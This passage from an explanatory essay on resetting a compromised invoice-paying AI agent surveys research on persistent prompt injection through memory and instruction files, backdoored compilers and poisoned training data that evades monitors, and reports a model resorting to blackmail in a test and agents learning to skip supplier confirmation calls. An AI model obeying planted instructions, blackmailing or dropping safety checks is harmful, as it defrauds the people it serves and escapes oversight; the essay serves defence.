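Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, show how old text can return without a new message from the attacker. Some agents regularly reread a list of tasks, so hostile text in that list reaches the model at the next scheduled reading. In three open-source agent frameworks, Zha and Wang found 31 stored items that an agent could write to and that the software later fed back to the model. In 26 of these, the text arrived in the same position as a user's request, where agents were more likely to obey it, although the paper doesn't give exact rates. A reset that misses one of these items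 can leave the attack in place. Even after a complete reset, the attack can return if the agent reads an old hostile message in a shared channel.

Zha and Wang's proposed defence restricts high-risk actions after an agent has read outside material. David C similarly recommends giving a model that processes someone's text only that person's privileges. For the invoice agent, this could mean that once it opens a supplier's document, it can't pay a new account until a person confirms the details. The company would have to add this rule during the reset, because the original configuration let the attack succeed.

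### Trusting the starting point

The original instructions may come from a stranger. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) note in *Bad Memory* that people share instruction files for coding agents in public repositories, and that anyone who copies one adopts every instruction in it. They tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with four models. Outside text rarely made an agent overwrite its own instruction files, but hostile instructions already in those files could affect current and later sessions. If the company's original file contained such an instruction, every reset would restore it.

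Reading the file carefully would help, but some parts of a computer system can't be checked this way. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave the classic demonstration. A compiler is a program that turns readable source code into a program the machine can run. Thompson altered a compiler in three steps:

1. He made it recognise the source code of the program that handles logins. When it compiled that program, it added a secret password that would open any account.
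2. He made it recognise its own source code too. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it added both alterations to the copy.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted the alterations from the source code.

From then on, the source code of both programs was clean, but the installed compiler kept adding the secret password to every new login program and both alterations to every new compiler. Someone who suspected a problem and rebuilt everything from the clean source would have got the secret password again. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't entirely write themselves.

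Programmers later learned to check for this by rebuilding the suspect compiler from its source with a second, independent compiler and testing whether the result matches. A language model has no equivalent source code. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers produced by training, and developers rely partly on screening the training data.

That screening can fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data could pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers didn't intend.

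Checking one batch of data at a time can also give a false result, because a batch's effect depends on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect alone could create a backdoor once clean data of the same kind was added. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In one test, a model trained only on the poisoned data gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the trigger was present. With clean data added, that rate rose to 15.7%, while the rate on ordinary prompts stayed close to the untrained model's. A safety test that didn't include the trigger would have missed the change.

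Models can also inherit traits from the models that helped train them, somewhat as Thompson's compilers did. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced two faults in a version of Google's Gemini largely to the older model that wrote its training answers. The new model was confused about dates, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly artificial test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the faults, but leaving those prompts out of the training data did not. Anthropic found that a model could pick up a liking for owls from lists of numbers written by a model that liked owls, though only if both had started from the same base model.

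None of these results shows that a commercial model contains a planted backdoor. Clarke and colleagues used small models and data they had built for the purpose, and the monitor in Anthropic's test was only one of several defences. The fraud at the invoice company didn't need a backdoor, since a sentence in a PDF was enough. But a reset gives the company no new evidence about the model. It returns the agent to a state the company trusted before day 0, for whatever reasons it had then.

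### Agents that change more than their notes

Some agents learn by rewriting their own skills or retraining part of their model. Chen, Feng and colleagues call an agent self-evolving if it updates any reusable part of itself from its own experience. They write its state at step *t* as

*A*ₜ = (Θₜ, *M*ₜ, *T*ₜ, *W*ₜ)

A reset has to return all four parts to their starting versions, so somebody must have recorded which versions those are.

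| Part | What it includes | What the company must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Θ, the model | Weights, and adapters (small sets of added weights that adjust a model) | The exact model version and each adapter in use |
| *M*, memory | Notes, summaries, saved context | Whether memory began empty, and if not, its original contents |
| *T*, tools and skills | Programs the agent can call, instructions for particular tasks | The version of each tool and skill |
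| *W*, workflow | Standing procedures, the division of work between agents | The original procedures and the agents involved |

Suppose the invoice agent had turned its payment on day 9 into a skill for paying X. If the company then emptied only *M*, the skill would still contain account B. If the agent had trained an adapter on its past payments, the adapter could retain the account number or the habit of accepting new bank details, and nobody could find either by reading the adapter.

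A self-evolving agent can also become less safe without an attacker. Chen, Feng and colleagues cite research in which experience from harmless tasks reduced agents' safety. They suggest this may happen because an agent tends to keep changes that helped it finish a task, but success at one task doesn't show that a change is safe to use elsewhere. For example, the invoice agent might learn that it finishes sooner when it skips the confirmation call to a supplier. A reset would remove this habit, but the agent could learn it again if it still judged its work by speed.

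This makes a successful reset hard to prove. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that researchers can show an attack works by finding one path to harm, but to prove recovery they have to check every relevant place where the harmful influence could become active again. A test on the day of the reset isn't enough for an agent that learns, so the company should let a copy work and learn for a while in a simulated environment, then test it again.

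### When the model has changed

Most companies don't have the weights of the model they use. A provider hosts it and may update or withdraw it. If the version from before day 0 is no longer available, the company can't restore the original configuration exactly. It can only use the old instructions with a different model, and any safety tests of the original configuration may no longer apply.

A change of model matters even more if the company keeps the old memory. Gadgil and colleagues note that a model may refuse a planted instruction but leave it in the memory files, where a weaker model could follow it later. The attack's success also varied considerably between the models they tested. So a memory store that has caused no trouble for a year may still contain an instruction that the current model ignores but another might follow. The new model could be safer, but the company has to rerun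 its tests to find out. It should also record the model version with every snapshot and use a fixed version if the provider offers one, so that an update doesn't change the agent without warning.

### Safety information that a reset erases

The invoice agent's memory also holds information that prevents harm. A reset erases M2, so the original approval limit applies again, as it would after a rollback. Gadgil and colleagues found that agents sometimes added security rules to their own memory, and a reset would erase those too.

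Memory is a poor place for such rules even without a reset. Chu cites a benchmark, EAL-Bench, showing that an agent can gain authority it never had when permissions or their withdrawals are recorded wrongly in memory, even with no attacker involved. If the company enforces the limit in its payment software, where the agent can't edit it, the limit survives both a reset and a poisoned note that tells the agent to ignore it.

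Losing payment records is more serious after a reset than after a rollback, because the agent forgets every payment it has made, not just those from the last twelve days. If it had worked for eight months, every old bill still in its folder would look unpaid. It also wouldn't know that X's genuine bill is waiting for someone's decision, that the bank is trying to recover $4,800, or which corrections the company still has to send.

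Before the reset agent starts work, the company should therefore remove the bills it has already paid from the folder and give the agent a short list of facts: the current approval limit, X's confirmed account number, the purchase-order rule, and the payments still in dispute. As after a rollback, the company should take each fact from its original source, not the old notes. A person can check four facts in an hour, but if the agent needs 400, the company has to sort through the old memory after all.
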